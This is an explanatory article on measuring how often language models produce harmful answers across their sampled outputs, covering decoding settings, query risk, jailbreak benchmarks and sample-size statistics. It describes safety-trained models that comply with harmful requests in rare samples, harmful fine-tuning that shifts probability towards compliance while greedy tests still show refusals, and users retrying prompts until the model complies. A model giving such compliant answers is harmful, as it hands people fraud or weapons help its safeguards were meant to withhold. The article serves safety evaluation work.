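# Measuring harmful outputs across a language model's whole output distribution

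## How a language model's answers vary and what a safety test sees

A large language model is a program that continues text. It answers a question piece by piece, and chat services usually pick each piece partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer each time. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud or weapons. This training makes harmful answers rarer but may not eliminate them, so a model that refuses a request nearly every time may still comply once in ten thousand tries. Most safety tests ask each harmful question once and record the answer. Newer work tries to estimate how often harmful answers occur across all the answers the model could give. Both measurements depend on how the model turns probabilities into text.

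### From token probabilities to whole answers

The pieces are tokens: words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model computes a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The software picks one token, appends it to the text, and the model computes a fresh set of probabilities for the next position. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give the usual decomposition, which for an answer $x$ of $L$ tokens to a question $c$ reads

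$$P(x \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} P(x_i \mid c, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. If every token in a 200-token answer has a probability of 98%, the whole answer has a probability of under 2%. Any particular text is therefore improbable, even an ordinary refusal, and the chance of harm is the sum of the probabilities of a great many harmful texts, each of them rare.

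A decoding method is the rule for picking tokens. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, but this does not always produce the most probable answer. Suppose token A has probability 60% and leads to ten equally likely endings, while token B has probability 40% and leads to one. Greedy decoding starts with A and finishes with a 6% answer, though a 40% answer was available. Finding the most probable whole text is computationally intractable for real models, as Holtzman and colleagues point out, so greedy decoding serves as an approximation.

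Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. Two settings commonly reshape the probabilities first. Temperature, $t$, divides the logits $u$ before the softmax:

$$p_l = \frac{\exp(u_l/t)}{\sum_{l'} \exp(u_{l'}/t)}.$$

A temperature $t$ of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, a lower one shifts probability towards the most likely token, and a higher one makes the probabilities more even. As $t$ approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

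Top-p truncation keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, deletes the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities. Top-k truncation keeps a fixed number of tokens instead. Holtzman and colleagues introduced top-p, under the name nucleus sampling, to improve text quality. At each step, tens of thousands of unlikely tokens together hold enough probability to derail a long text, and GPT-2, the model they studied, drifted into gibberish under plain sampling. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) notes that softmax gives every token some probability, so only truncation removes any token completely.

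A toy case shows how much these settings affect the rate of rare harm. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, one that begins a refusal (99%) and one that begins compliance (1%). Temperature raises the 99-to-1 odds to the power $1/t$. At temperature 0.5 the odds become $99^2$, or 9,801 to 1, and compliance falls to about 0.01%. At temperature 2 they become $\sqrt{99}$, or roughly 10 to 1, and compliance rises to about 9%. Top-p at 0.95 removes compliance altogether, because the refusal token's 99% already exceeds the 95% threshold. In the last column below, a harmful answer has to pass two such 1% steps in a row.

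| Decoding setting | One 1% step | Two 1% steps |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.000001% |
| Temperature 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Temperature 2 | 9.1% | 0.83% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

The settings also interact. If the software applies temperature 2 first and top-p 0.95 afterwards, the refusal token has a probability of only about 91%. That is below the top-p threshold, so the compliance token stays in the set with its 9%. Truncation applies at every position in a long answer, so excluding any one of its tokens makes that exact text impossible.

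The output distribution, meaning the probabilities of all possible answers to one question, depends on both the model and its decoding settings. A model has a definite compliance rate only at a specified temperature and truncation setting.

Users cannot always choose these settings. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature, top-p and top-k, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted an error message from a model that accepts only the default temperature of 1. Outside testers cannot request greedy answers from such models. Even at temperature 0, identical requests may produce different answers. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), a study of automated marking, attributes this variation to the batching of requests and to mixture-of-experts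 routing, in which different parts of the network handle different tokens.

### The standard safety test

A typical safety test asks a model a set of harmful questions, takes one answer to each, and has a judge label each answer harmful or not. The share of questions that get a harmful answer is called the success rate, meaning the attacker's success. Many tests also use an attack, often called a jailbreak, which rewords the question or adds text to it to get past the model's refusal. *Position* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026) reviews this pipeline and finds that commonly used sets hold only 100 to 500 prompts and that greedy decoding is the dominant way of producing the answer, although deployed chatbots sample. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes using a single answer as typical of language model evaluation in general, and reports that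 greedy decoding beat sampling on most of the tasks tested. That is a decent reason to use greedy decoding to measure what a model can do, but a poor reason to use it to measure how often the model does something it usually avoids.

Two question sets recur in most of the studies discussed later. One is HarmBench, which Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, built to make attacks and defences comparable across papers. It contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 that involve an image, in categories such as cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, misinformation and harassment. For a behaviour $y$ and test cases $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the attack success rate is

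$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} c(f(x_i), y),$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the model's answer and the judge $c$ returns 1 if the answer exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The answer is a single greedy completion of 512 tokens. Mazeika and colleagues chose greedy decoding for efficiency, following earlier work, and they fixed the length because they had seen it change success rates by up to 30% under the cruder string-matching judges of the time. Their own judge for most behaviours is a version of Llama 2 13B that they fine-tuned for the purpose; for copyright behaviours a separate program checks whether the protected text appears.

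StrongREJECT, the work of Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, is smaller: 313 questions in six categories (illegal goods and services, non-violent crimes, hate and discrimination, disinformation, violence, and sexual content). Its makers kept only questions that the leading models of the day refused and that had checkable answers. Their complaint about earlier tests was that these counted any failure to refuse as a success, even when the answer was useless to an attacker. The StrongREJECT judge grades usefulness instead:

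$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}.$$

The judge rates specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5, and the formula uses those ratings rescaled to between 0 and 1. An answer that does not refuse and gets a 4 for specificity and a 3 for convincingness scores $(0.75 + 0.5)/2$, or 0.625. The judge has two versions, a written rubric for any capable model and a fine-tuned Gemma 2B that runs on one graphics card. Souly and colleagues checked both against human labels on 1,361 answers. On the 0-to-1 scale, the rubric overshot the human scores by 0.012 on average, the HarmBench judge by 0.013, and a search for refusal phrases by 0.484. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reprints the rubric, including its instruction to "err on the side of giving higher scores" when in doubt.

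These judges measure different things. HarmBench gives full credit for an attempt, even malicious code with a bug in it, because Mazeika and colleagues wanted to separate a model's safeguards from its competence. StrongREJECT gives vague or unconvincing answers a lower score. A measured probability of harm is therefore the probability that an answer meets the chosen judge's criteria for harm.

### Query risk

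The success rate describes a set of questions. The quantity underneath it belongs to one question. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, call it query risk and define it as the probability that one sampled answer is harmful:

$$Q(c) = \mathbb{P}_{x \sim p(\cdot \mid c)}[h(x; c) = 1] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(\cdot \mid c)}[h(x; c)].$$

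Here $p(\cdot \mid c)$ is the output distribution for question $c$, and $h$ is the judge's verdict, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The two expressions are equal because the average of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is the share of ones. Query risk is the sum of $p(x \mid c)\,h(x; c)$ over every possible answer $x$, or the total probability of all the answers the judge would flag. If the judge gives graded scores, a cut-off must first convert them to 0 or 1. Angell and colleagues use the fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge, which returns 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and count 0.75 and above as harmful. They sample at temperature 1.

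Greedy decoding is a degenerate case of this definition because it puts all the probability on one answer, so query risk can only be 0 or 1. A single sampled answer is a little better because it is drawn from the right distribution, but if a question has a query risk of one in a thousand, the answer will be harmless 999 times in 1,000. Angell and colleagues sampled the same questions thousands of times and found that query risk is often above zero even when the greedy answer is a refusal.

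### Two sources of variation

A test result can vary because the tester happened to pick these questions, and because the model happened to give these answers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two. He treats the $n$ questions of a test as a random draw from a much larger pool. If $x_i$ is the expected score on question $i$ (with a yes-or-no judge, its query risk) and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of a single answer's score around it, then the variance of the average score is

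$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{n}.$$

The first term in the numerator comes from differences between questions, and the second comes from randomness in the answers. Asking more questions shrinks both contributions, while taking $K$ answers to each question divides only the second by $K$.

Two imaginary models can have the same average risk but distribute it differently. The first has a query risk of 1% on every harmful question in the pool. The second always complies with one question in a hundred and never with the rest. A test that draws questions at random and samples one answer to each cannot distinguish the models, however many questions it uses, because each verdict is harmful with probability 1% in both cases. Sampling a thousand answers to each question would reveal that the first model's harmful answers are in the tail of its answers to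 every question, whereas the second model's all come from a small tail of questions. The remedies would also differ, since a developer could find and patch the second model's bad questions one by one. Angell and colleagues make the same distinction between a distribution of inputs and a distribution of outputs, and they argue that existing safety tests have mostly explored the inputs.

Miller advises only modest repetition of answers because he is estimating the average score. In his worked example, where expected scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a second answer per question cuts the variance of that average by a third, and further answers can't bring the total reduction above two thirds. Estimating the query risk of individual questions takes far more repetition if that risk is expected to be small.

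He also warns against lowering the temperature to make results less noisy. On a one-token, true-or-false test, temperature 0 rounds each expected score to 0 or 1, which can move the average. For example, expected scores spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 average 2/3 when answers are sampled, but 3/4 at temperature 0. When harm is rare, its rate rounds down to 0, so on such a test the first imaginary model, harmful 1% of the time on every prompt, would get a perfect score at temperature 0. Long answers don't always follow this pattern, since the temperature 0 answer can be harmful even when most sampled answers are not.

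### At least one harmful answer

Query risk concerns a single draw. If someone draws $n$ independent answers to a question with query risk $p$, each is harmless with probability $1-p$, all of them are harmless with probability $(1-p)^n$, and so

$$P(\text{at least one harmful}) = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

The expected number of harmful answers, $np$, is close to the probability of at least one when $np$ is small, but the two diverge as $np$ approaches 1. With $p$ at one in a million and $n$ at 1,000, both are about 0.001. With a million draws at the same $p$, the expected number is 1, but the probability of at least one harmful answer is about 63%. If a model produces those million draws every day, about 37% of days have no harmful answer, 37% have exactly one, and 26% have two or more, for an average of one a day.

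In a footnote, Angell and colleagues confuse the expected number of harmful outputs with the probability of at least one. They use these same numbers to conclude that such a model would on average produce at least one harmful output each day, and support this by setting $1-(1-p)^n$ approximately equal to $np = 1$. The average of one a day is right, but the formula gives a probability of 63%, not 100%. The error doesn't affect their larger point, because at a billion queries a day the expected count is 1,000 and a day without a harmful output is practically impossible.

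The formula assumes independent draws with the same $p$, as when fresh conversations open with the same question under the same settings. Retries inside one conversation break this assumption because the model's earlier answers become part of its input, and $p$ changes with each attempt. Real traffic also mixes questions of very different risk, so the product of the separate $(1-p_i)$ terms replaces $(1-p)^n$.

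## Why one greedy answer can miss harmful behaviour

The argument against testing a model with one greedy answer per question has four premises:

- Users of deployed models receive sampled answers.
- The greedy answer does not reveal how much probability the model gives to other answers.
- Those other answers include harmful ones.
- People use the models heavily enough for the harmful ones to appear.

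The definition of greedy decoding implies that a greedy answer reveals very little. The other premises are empirical, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

### What users receive

Beyer and colleagues claim that deployed chatbots sample their answers. They base this on research into decoding methods, not on any company's account of its settings, but the restrictions described earlier also support it, since customers don't get greedy answers from a model that accepts only a temperature of 1. The claim doesn't hold for programmers who call a model from their own software and set the temperature to 0, where the service allows it.

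Chat products can also sample more than one answer per question. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) points to the regenerate button, which samples a new answer, and to best-of-k decoding, in which the service samples several answers and shows the one it scores highest. Regenerating raises the user's chance of seeing a rare answer. Best-of-k could raise or lower that chance, depending on which answers the scoring favours.

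### How probability moves while the greedy answer stays the same

Suppose the first token of an answer determines whether the model refuses or complies. The refusal token has a probability of 90%, the compliance token 2%, and a third token, which might open a clarifying question, 8%. After a change to the model, these probabilities become 55%, 40% and 5%. Greedy decoding picks the refusal token both times, so a greedy test doesn't detect the change. But a user who samples at temperature 1 would now get compliance 40% of the time, up from 2%.

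| | Refusal | Compliance | Other | Greedy answer | Compliance at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% | 2% | 8% | Refusal | 0.05% |
| After | 55% | 40% | 5% | Refusal | 34% |

The last column shows that a low temperature protects well against compliance when compliance is unlikely, but poorly once it is almost as likely as refusal.

The logits show how late a greedy test reacts. At temperature 1 the gap between two tokens' logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities,

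$$u_{\text{refuse}} - u_{\text{comply}} = \ln\frac{p_{\text{refuse}}}{p_{\text{comply}}},$$

which is $\ln 45 \approx 3.81$ before the change and $\ln 1.375 \approx 0.32$ after it. The greedy answer flips when the gap reaches zero. The model has therefore covered about 92% of the distance to a harmful greedy answer, and the test has registered none of it. If the gap closed by another 0.32 and a little more, the result for this question would jump from 0 to 1.

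A model may start to comply and then refuse, which is one reason Beyer and colleagues criticise attacks that target only a fixed opening phrase. The probability of a compliant first token is therefore only a rough guide to query risk.

*The Safety Illusion of Greedy Decoding*, a 2026 ICML paper, reports this pattern in real models and calls it compliant leakage. It studies harmful fine-tuning, an attack that weakens a finished model's refusals by training it further on harmful examples. The models had a defence called Booster, which a developer applies once, during safety training, before any attack. After an attack, they still looked safe under greedy decoding but complied with harmful requests under sampling. Probability had moved from refusal tokens to compliant tokens, but the most probable token was still a refusal.

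The paper attributes the failure to the kind of penalty Booster uses, which considers a single step of a simulated attack and treats tokens one at a time. Such a penalty does not detect the gradual redistribution over the many steps of a real attack. The proposed remedy supervises the leakage during fine-tuning, over the whole attack, and it consistently reduced harmfulness under sampling.

These models had been deliberately attacked, so the finding doesn't show how common leakage is in models that nobody has tampered with. It matters most for people who design defences, because a developer who adjusts a defence until the greedy test finds no harmful output may only have kept the refusal token as the most likely token.

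### Harmful answers in 10,000 draws

Angell and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that ordinary safety-trained models have harmful answers among their less likely ones. They asked five open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) the 313 StrongREJECT questions as written, without any jailbreak. For each model and question, they generated one greedy answer and sampled 10,000 answers at temperature 1, about 15.7 million samples in all. The fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge labelled the answers using the 0.75 cut-off described earlier.

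| Model | Questions with a harmful greedy answer | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% | 82.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% | 72.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% | 62.3 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% | 26.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% | 17.6 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the greedy test flags five questions and repeated sampling flags about 230. Olmo-3-7B has the lowest count under both methods, but its count still rises from one to 56. Angell and colleagues describe the increase across the five models as 6- to 60-fold. The upper end of that range comes from Olmo, and one more harmful greedy answer would have halved Olmo's ratio. Differences in percentage points are less sensitive to such small counts.

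The large figures are shares of questions with at least one answer judged harmful, not shares of answers. A question counts once whether 1 or 9,000 of its 10,000 answers were harmful, so the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B does not mean that 74.0% of its answers were harmful. If each of its roughly 230 flagged questions had produced exactly one harmful answer, about 0.007% of all its answers would have been harmful. The real share is almost certainly higher, but the table doesn't show how much higher. Some questions may also have been counted only because the judge mislabelled a harmless answer.

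Sampling also separates Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which tie at 1.6% on the greedy test. Llama has fewer flagged questions than Qwen up to about 1,000 samples per question, but more after that, and at 10,000 samples its rate is ten percentage points higher. This suggests that Qwen has more questions with a query risk above roughly one in a thousand, while Llama has more with a non-zero risk below that. If so, which model is safer depends on how many times each question is asked.

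Angell and colleagues conclude that measuring harm question by question can change safety rankings. It does for this pair. The other three models rank the same in both columns, with Llama-3.2-1B the worst, Phi-4 second best and Olmo-3-7B the best. So the greedy test ranked these five models fairly well, but it badly overestimated how many questions were free of risk.

### When one answer agrees with the majority

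*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026), a second study of repeated sampling, reports a figure that seems to contradict this. For Llama-3.1-8B, a single answer agrees with the multi-sample verdict 92.5% of the time. The study gave four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters 876 harmful prompts, 491 from AdvBench (an older set of harmful instructions) and 385 from HarmBench. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1). A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance, and the most common label for a prompt was its verdict.

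The 92.5% mixes all four temperatures. Larsen also fixed the temperature and took the majority label of the five answers as the verdict. Agreement then fell steadily as temperature rose:

| Temperature | One answer agrees with the majority of five |
|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 98.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% |
| 1 | 90.3% |

The single answer is itself one of the five that decide the verdict, which raises these numbers a little.

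The two studies are compatible because a majority label does not reflect rare events. If a model had a query risk of 0.1% on every question, one sampled answer would match the majority verdict 99.9% of the time, so single answers would be almost perfectly reliable by Larsen's measure. But with 10,000 samples per question, the chance of at least one harmful answer would be $1 - 0.999^{10{,}000}$, or over 99.99%, and practically every question would enter Angell and colleagues' count. Twenty samples per question would include a harmful answer only about 2% of the time.

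The 98.7% in the greedy decoding row measures how well the method repeats itself, because the verdict there comes from five greedy answers to the same prompt. It does not measure what the model produces when it samples, so it does not justify greedy tests.

Larsen also counted the prompts whose label changed at least once in the 20 answers. Between 18% and 28% did, depending on the model, with an average of 24.9%. Partial answers explain much of this variation, since the average drops to 17.8% if they count as compliance and to 11.4% if they count as refusals.

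Much of the remaining disagreement seems to concern copyright. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers shared a label. By that rule, 89.3% of the 112 copyright prompts were unstable, while none of the 15 self-harm prompts were. These category figures are rough, since they imply about 132 unstable prompts across copyright, hacking and misinformation, which is more than the total Larsen reports for any one model. If the pattern is right, though, many of the label changes occur on requests that are debatably harmful. That is a different problem from a rare harmful answer to a request the model nearly always refuses.

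In a smaller example, Joshi and colleagues picked a jailbreak prompt whose greedy answer was safe and found 3 harmful answers among 16. The estimated query risk is 19%, but with so few answers the 95% confidence interval is about 4% to 46%. They chose the prompt to make the point, so the example shows that such prompts exist but not how common they are. They also claim that greedy tests miss more of the risk in more capable models, but the caption of the supporting table refers to simulations, so the table is not evidence about real models.

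### Whether use is heavy enough

People query language models billions of times a day, as Angell and colleagues note. Most of those queries are harmless. But suppose a service handles a billion queries a day, one in 10,000 is a harmful request, and the average query risk of those requests is also one in 10,000. The service would then give about ten harmful answers a day. If either guess is off by a factor of ten, the number could be one or a hundred.

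The models in the 10,000-sample table are also not typical of services on that scale. Four of the five have between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and a large provider can add safeguards outside the model. Beyer and colleagues note that a provider could, for example, detect and filter a user who sends many near-identical prompts. Such a filter would be less effective against a thousand different users who each send the prompt once.

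Where query risk is high, a single user can get a harmful answer by asking repeatedly. Larsen looked at the 454 combinations of prompt and model, out of 3,504, in which at least one of the 20 answers complied. The median expected number of attempts before the first compliance was two, and 69% of these combinations would produce a compliant answer within five. These figures overstate the risk for harmful prompts in general, because a prompt with a compliance rate far below one in 20 would usually have shown no compliance and been left out.

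The premise is therefore plausible for a popular service, and for any service whose users can retry questions that have a substantial query risk. It could be false for a model with few users and very low query risks.

### Reproducibility

Greedy tests take little compute, and anyone who reruns one should get the same answers. This lets two laboratories compare models without the slight random variation that sampled tests show from run to run.

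In practice, greedy answers vary too. Larsen compared five greedy answers to each prompt and found that the text was identical all five times for 73.4% of prompts with Llama-3.1-8B, but for only 17.6% with Qwen 2.5 7B. Joshi and colleagues explain that this happens because computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on which other users' requests the server is processing at the same moment. If the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 50.0% and 49.9%, the rounding can swap them, and the rest of the answer may then differ as well.

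Most of these differences are harmless changes of wording. Between 4.9% and 12.0% of prompts, depending on the model, received more than one label across the five greedy answers. Some of this variation came from the judge, which sometimes gave different labels to identical texts.

Sampling is also reproducible, in a sense that Joshi and colleagues call distributional. Two laboratories that draw enough answers under the same settings should find similar proportions of harmful ones, even if no two texts match. That is enough to measure query risk. Sampling takes far more computing time than the greedy test, though, and the greedy test may be good enough for comparisons that only concern large differences between models.

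### Capability scores

Another defence of greedy decoding is that its answers usually score better. Song and colleagues compared greedy scores with the average score of answers sampled at temperature 1. On HumanEval, which consists of programming problems, Llama-3-8B scored 58.5% with greedy decoding and 31.8% with sampling. On GSM8K, which consists of grade-school mathematics problems, Qwen2-7B scored 83.5% with greedy decoding and 72.0% with sampling. The main exception was AlpacaEval, which compares open-ended answers with those of a reference model. Sampling scored slightly higher on it for six of the seven models.

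A programming problem has far more wrong answers than right ones, so each random choice can introduce an error. Sampling may also make the same model fail to refuse harmful requests more often than it does with greedy decoding, and customers who receive sampled answers will see those failures.

A greedy answer can be unrepresentative of a model's outputs. On one mathematics problem in their study, Qwen2-7B was correct under greedy decoding but wrong in 89% of 128 samples. If the same mismatch occurred on a harmful request, a greedy test could pass a model that usually complies or fail one that usually refuses.

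Rankings of capable models can also depend on decoding. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, Qwen2-7B narrowly beat Llama-3-8B under greedy decoding (23.7 to 23.5) but lost under sampling (16.1 to 18.4).

Some of Song and colleagues' results favour greedy testing. They found that alignment training, which adjusts a model towards answers people prefer, reduced the spread of scores between sampled runs on several benchmarks. When a model's answers vary less, its greedy answer is a better guide to the rest. But rare exceptions can still occur when average scores vary less, and all five models in the 10,000-sample test had gone through safety training.

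### Greedy answers that overstate risk

A greedy test can also overstate harmful behaviour. Suppose the compliance token has a probability of 40%, while refusals start with "I" 35% of the time and "Sorry" 25% of the time. Greedy decoding complies, so the test scores the question as a certain failure, although the model refuses in 60% of samples. Beyer and colleagues warn that an attack prompt that succeeds against greedy decoding may not work reliably on a deployed model that samples.

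Larsen's averages also suggest that sampling does not always increase harm. The average share of compliant answers was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, even though the labels varied more at that temperature. Larsen suggests that high temperatures may produce less coherent text that fails to engage with the request, which would make the lower share a poor sign of safety.

*Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) shows a similar problem in measuring how many passages from a model's training data an attacker can extract. Greedy decoding recovered more passages than one random sample per passage did. Random sampling overtook greedy decoding after 3 to 81 samples per passage, and about 20 were enough in all but one case. The greedy result therefore overstated the risk from an attacker who tries once and understated the risk from one who tries repeatedly.

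So a tester cannot correct a greedy result by multiplying it by a safety factor. The result is too low for some questions and too high for others, and the tester has to sample to find out which.

### Deploying the model greedily

A developer could accept this argument and respond by giving users greedy answers. The greedy test would then measure the answers users receive to the tested questions. Larsen recommends lower temperatures for safety-critical uses for similar reasons. Averaged over the four models, 7.8% of prompts changed label between runs at temperature 0, compared with 19.4% at temperature 1.

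Only a developer who controls the decoding can restrict a model to greedy answers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can choose the temperature, and so can customers of some commercial services. Greedy deployment also doesn't remove the variation in users' wording. Each rewording has its own greedy answer, and Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording can change query risk by orders of magnitude.

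Nondeterminism in serving is a weaker reply. Rounding errors are so small that they can only swap tokens that are nearly tied. In the toy case of leakage, with refusal at 55% and compliance at 40%, no rounding error would turn the refusal into compliance. Rounding errors can still change an answer indirectly, because a long answer involves hundreds of token choices, and an early swap between two harmless words can lead to a different continuation. Joshi and colleagues cite work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on capability tests varied by ten percentage points or more between supposedly identical runs at temperature 0. Larsen's label changes under greedy decoding suggest that safety results can vary too, though less than under sampling.

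Speculative decoding is a common way to speed up a model, in which a small draft model proposes tokens and the main model checks them. At temperature 0, this should produce the same answer as the main model alone, apart from rounding. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) found that the method made no detectable difference to safety in 16,783 core samples and 44,066 further matched ones, even when the draft model had undergone adversarial training. The study covered two model families and one serving program. Operators can remove most of the rounding variation with software that always performs additions in the same order, though this slows the model down.

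Greedy deployment also has a drawback that sampling lacks. Joshi and colleagues point out that once somebody finds a prompt with a harmful greedy answer, the prompt works reliably for anyone who repeats it. For the question with compliance at 40% and refusal split between two tokens, the model complies two times in five under sampling and every time under greedy decoding.

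## How many samples a rare harmful answer requires, and how judge errors distort the count

A tester who samples answers instead of using greedy decoding has to decide how many to sample. A few hundred are enough to measure a common behaviour, but the number needed grows in inverse proportion to the behaviour's rate. For a harmful answer that occurs once in 10,000 tries, a decent estimate takes about a million sampled answers to a single question. At such low rates, the judge's mistakes can also outnumber the harmful answers.

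### The error of a brute-force estimate

Suppose a question has query risk $p$, and a tester samples $k$ answers and finds $S$ harmful ones. The brute-force estimate is $S/k$. Each verdict is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so it has variance $p(1-p)$. Averaging $k$ independent verdicts divides the variance by $k$, and the standard error is the square root of the result. An error of 0.0001 hardly matters if $p$ is 10%, but it is as large as the quantity itself if $p$ is 0.0001. The useful measure is therefore the standard error divided by $p$:

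$$\text{relative standard error} = \frac{1}{p}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{k}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pk}}.$$

For small $p$ this is close to $1/\sqrt{pk}$, where $pk$ is the expected number of harmful answers, so precision depends on that number. One expected harmful answer gives an error of about 100%, and a hundred give about 10%.

| Query risk | Samples for a 100% error | Samples for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
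| 1 in 100 | about 100 | about 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1,000 | about 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 10,000 | about 1 million |
| 1 in a million | about 1 million | about 100 million |

If $p$ is 0.0001 and each test uses 10,000 samples, 37% of tests would estimate the risk at zero, 37% would match the true value by chance, and 26% would overestimate it by a factor of two or more.

Common events are much easier to measure. Beyer and colleagues give the example of an attack that succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts. The estimated success rate of 50% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, or 8% of its value, which they call significant uncertainty. A tester would need 1.5 million samples to reach the same relative precision for a risk of one in 10,000.

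A million samples for each of the 313 StrongREJECT questions would come to 313 million answers per model, a hundred times as many as Angell and colleagues sampled. They turned to importance sampling because it needs fewer samples.

### Confidence intervals for small counts

A standard error describes a roughly symmetrical spread around the estimate, which is a poor description when the count is 0, 1 or 2. The Clopper-Pearson interval works directly from the binomial distribution instead. For a 95% interval, the upper limit is the value of $p$ at which $S$ or fewer harmful answers would turn up only 2.5% of the time. The lower limit is the value at which $S$ or more would turn up only 2.5% of the time. In the usual notation, with $B(q; a, b)$ for the $q$-th quantile of a beta distribution and $\alpha = 0.05$,

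$$B\left(\tfrac{\alpha}{2};\, S,\, k-S+1\right) \le p \le B\left(1-\tfrac{\alpha}{2};\, S+1,\, k-S\right).$$

The interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time, whatever that value is. It tends to be a little wider than necessary.

| Harmful answers in 10,000 | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0000025 to 0.00056 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.00048 to 0.0018 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0081 to 0.012 |

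A single harmful answer in 10,000 samples is compatible with risks that differ by a factor of more than 200. With ten harmful answers, the factor is about four. In a footnote on the noise in their brute-force estimates, Angell and colleagues give the interval for ten harmful answers as $4.8 \times 10^{-4}$ to $1.8 \times 10^{-4}$. The upper end is smaller than the lower end because of a slip in the exponent, and should be $1.8 \times 10^{-3}$.

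If no answer is harmful, only an upper limit is of interest, and all 5% of the permitted error can go to that side. The chance of $k$ harmless answers in a row is $(1-p)^k$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/k} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{k} \approx \frac{3}{k}.$$

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on query risk after 10,000 harmless answers is about 0.0003, so the question could still produce a harmful answer as often as once in 3,300 tries. The bound is about 14% after twenty harmless answers and 95% after a single one. Showing that a question's risk is below one in a million requires about three million answers, all harmless.

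The rule applies to one question at a time. With 313 questions, about 16 of the bounds could be wrong even if the tester did everything correctly. To have 95% confidence that all 313 bounds hold at once, the tester can divide the permitted error of 5% by 313. The bound for a question with no harmful answer in 10,000 then rises from 0.0003 to about 0.0009.

### Proven bounds, and what sampling revealed about unlearning

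Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) turned this kind of reasoning into a set of test metrics in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*. They apply the metrics mainly to unlearning, which means altering a trained model so that it no longer reproduces particular information, such as personal data or copyrighted text. Even a small rate of leakage can matter a great deal, since one correct answer may reveal a password. The metrics work with any score between 0 and 1 for a single answer, and they bound some feature of that score's distribution. The samples must be independent, but the distribution can have any shape.

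| What the metric bounds | Basis of the proof |
|---|---|
| Probability that the next answer leaks, with a yes-or-no judge | Clopper-Pearson upper limit |
| Probability that the next answer scores above a threshold $x$ | Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality |
| Average score | The same inequality, summed over the range of scores |
| Standard deviation of the score | The same inequality, combined with the limits on the average |

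The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality limits how far the observed distribution of scores can stray from the true one. If $F_n(x)$ is the share of $n$ sampled answers that score $x$ or less, then with probability at least $1-\alpha$

$$P(\text{score} > x) \le 1 - F_n(x) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

for every threshold $x$ at once. The bounds on the average follow because the average of a score between 0 and 1 equals 1 minus the area under its cumulative distribution, so limits on the distribution are also limits on the average.

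The inequality requires many samples for rare events because its margin is the same at every threshold. Scholten and colleagues used 1,024 samples and 99% confidence, which gives a margin of 4.7 percentage points. If none of the 1,024 answers leaked anything, the upper bound on the probability of leakage would be 4.7% with the general metric and 0.45% with the Clopper-Pearson metric. Lowering the bound to 0.0001, again with no leaks observed, takes about 46,000 samples with the Clopper-Pearson metric and about 230 million with the general one. A tester with graded scores who is interested in a single threshold, such as the 0.75 cut-off that Angell and colleagues apply, does better to convert the scores to yes or no and use the Clopper-Pearson metric.

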